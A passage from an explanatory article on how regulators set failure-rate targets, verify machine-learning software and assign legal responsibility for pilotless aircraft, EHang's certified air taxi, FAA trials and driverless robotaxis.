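1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

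This meets the target easily. But if one failure in every 1,000 has a cause that disables both computers, such as a fire or a shared design fault, the aircraft will lose both about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Ice blocked several airspeed probes at the same time on Air France flight 447, and fragments from an engine damaged several systems at once on Qantas flight 32. The accuracy of the calculation therefore depends on how completely engineers have listed the possible failures and how well they understand the connections between them.

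Without pilots, more failures would have to meet stricter targets. Engineers can now treat many failures as less serious because a crew could deal with them. A fault that gives pilots noticeably more work, but a manageable amount, may happen as often as once in 100,000 hours. If the same fault would destroy an aircraft without pilots, the limit becomes 10,000 times stricter. Mistakes in judging what a crew can handle can have serious consequences, as when Boeing misjudged how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure.

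The target would also cover decisions. If a captain picks the wrong airport today, investigators count it as human error, but on a pilotless aircraft it would be a system failure. Someone would have to list the decisions that software could get catastrophically wrong and show that each error was unlikely enough. Even then, if 100 kinds of catastrophic failure each happened once per billion hours, together they would cause one accident every ten million hours. That is more than twice the rate at which today's jets have fatal accidents from all the causes that Airbus counts.

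The targets have nonetheless helped make aircraft extremely reliable. They work best for parts that have a backup and whose failures engineers understand from long experience.

### Software trained on examples

Engineers cannot calculate a failure rate for software as they do for a pump, because software does not wear out. It fails in situations that its programmers handled wrongly. Regulators therefore look at how developers wrote and checked the software. For the most critical functions, developers must write down what the software is supposed to do, link each piece of code to one of those requirements, and test every decision in the code.

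This approach is hard to apply to machine learning, which robotaxis use to recognise what is around them. Training automatically sets millions of numbers inside the program, and no engineer can say which requirement each one serves. Running every line of code reveals little, because the same lines process a clear runway and one with a truck on it. The developer also cannot list every image the software would misread.

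More testing helps, but the rule of three applies here too. To show that software misreads fewer than one runway in a billion, a developer would need three billion independent test landings with no errors. A simulator could run that many, but only with the hazards its designers thought to include. A second copy of the software would not help much, because it would probably make the same mistake.

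One solution is to have simpler, conventional software check each path the learned software proposes and reject any that would break a fixed limit, such as a minimum height. Engineers can then verify the conventional software with the usual methods. This works well when there is a simple safe response, as in the F-16's ground collision avoidance system. It is much less useful for deciding whether a damaged airliner should turn back or land on a river, because no fixed limit can determine the answer.

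Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. Before releasing new software, the company lists hazards, sets a standard for each, and gathers evidence from simulation, road tests and other methods. After the release, it checks its judgement against crash statistics. An aircraft manufacturer could make a similar argument, but crash statistics would be a much weaker check, because a dangerous flaw might not cause an accident for years and could then kill hundreds of people at once.

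### What regulators require now

Current rules differ in how much they let software do, and in whom they hold responsible:

| Operation | What the rules allow | Who is legally responsible for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| American airliner | At least two pilots on board | The captain, along with the airline |
| EHang air taxi in China | Passengers with no pilot on board, on approved routes | The company that holds the operating certificate |
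| FAA trial programme | Real missions before the aircraft has a type certificate | The pilot in command, on board or on the ground |
| Small American drone | Normally one drone per remote pilot, within sight | The remote pilot |
| Robotaxi in Texas | No driver on board | The owner of the driving system, for traffic offences |
| Robotaxi in California | No driver on board, with a link to a remote operator | The manufacturer, which receives police notices |

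An American airline has to name one of its two pilots as pilot in command, who has the final say over the flight and is directly responsible for its safety, even when the autopilot is on. The airline and the manufacturer have legal duties too, but neither can overrule that pilot during an emergency. Europe also requires two pilots on airliners, and EASA has put off any reduction until cockpits change. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international aviation, a pilotless airliner could fly over another country only with that country's special permission.

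China has gone furthest in allowing passenger flights without a pilot. In October 2023 its aviation regulator certified the EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft made by the Chinese company EHang. The aircraft has no controls for the people on board and follows a planned route while staff watch from a control centre on the ground. In March 2025 the regulator issued the first certificates allowing companies to carry paying passengers in it, starting with uses such as sightseeing.

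A regulator has certified a passenger aircraft without a pilot, EHang's EH216-S, but its flights are much easier than an airliner's. It flies at most about 30 kilometres and stays close to approved landing sites. Even 100,000 flights without a fatal accident would rule out only a fatal accident rate above one in 33,000 flights, so the regulator must have relied mainly on engineering analysis, tests and restrictions on where the aircraft flies.

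The FAA is still gathering experience through a trial programme that began flights in July 2026 and should last at least three years (Daleo, 2026, *DOT's 26-State Electric and Autonomous Aircraft Trials Officially Begin*). According to AIN, the agency will use what the companies learn to write rules for new kinds of aircraft. The flights can reveal problems with routes, radio calls and workload, but there will be far too few to measure a fatal accident rate. Each flight also has a named person in charge, such as the remote pilot who commanded Joby's Caravan.

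The FAA's drone rules suggest how that could change. Under existing rules for drones weighing less than 55 pounds, a licensed remote pilot is responsible for each flight and must normally keep the drone in sight. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules, known as Part 108, for drones of up to 1,320 pounds that fly out of sight. The company would be mainly responsible for these flights, and its staff would oversee largely automated flights instead of piloting each drone. The proposal covers uses such as deliveries and farming, but not carrying passengers.

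Several states have moved responsibility for driverless cars from individuals to companies. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator when a car breaks a traffic law. So Waymo, rather than the assistant in Michigan, is responsible under traffic law for the car that passed the Austin school bus in January. In California, police had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke the law, but since July 2026 they have been able to send a notice to the manufacturer. The state law that allows this also requires a voice link between emergency workers and a remote operator.

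The United States requires a federal licence to command an aircraft remotely, but not to advise a robotaxi in traffic. Federal regulators can order recalls of robotaxis and require crash reports, but no federal standard sets the qualifications of remote staff or how many cars each may assist. Senator Markey's office announced in March that he was preparing a bill to regulate remote operators.
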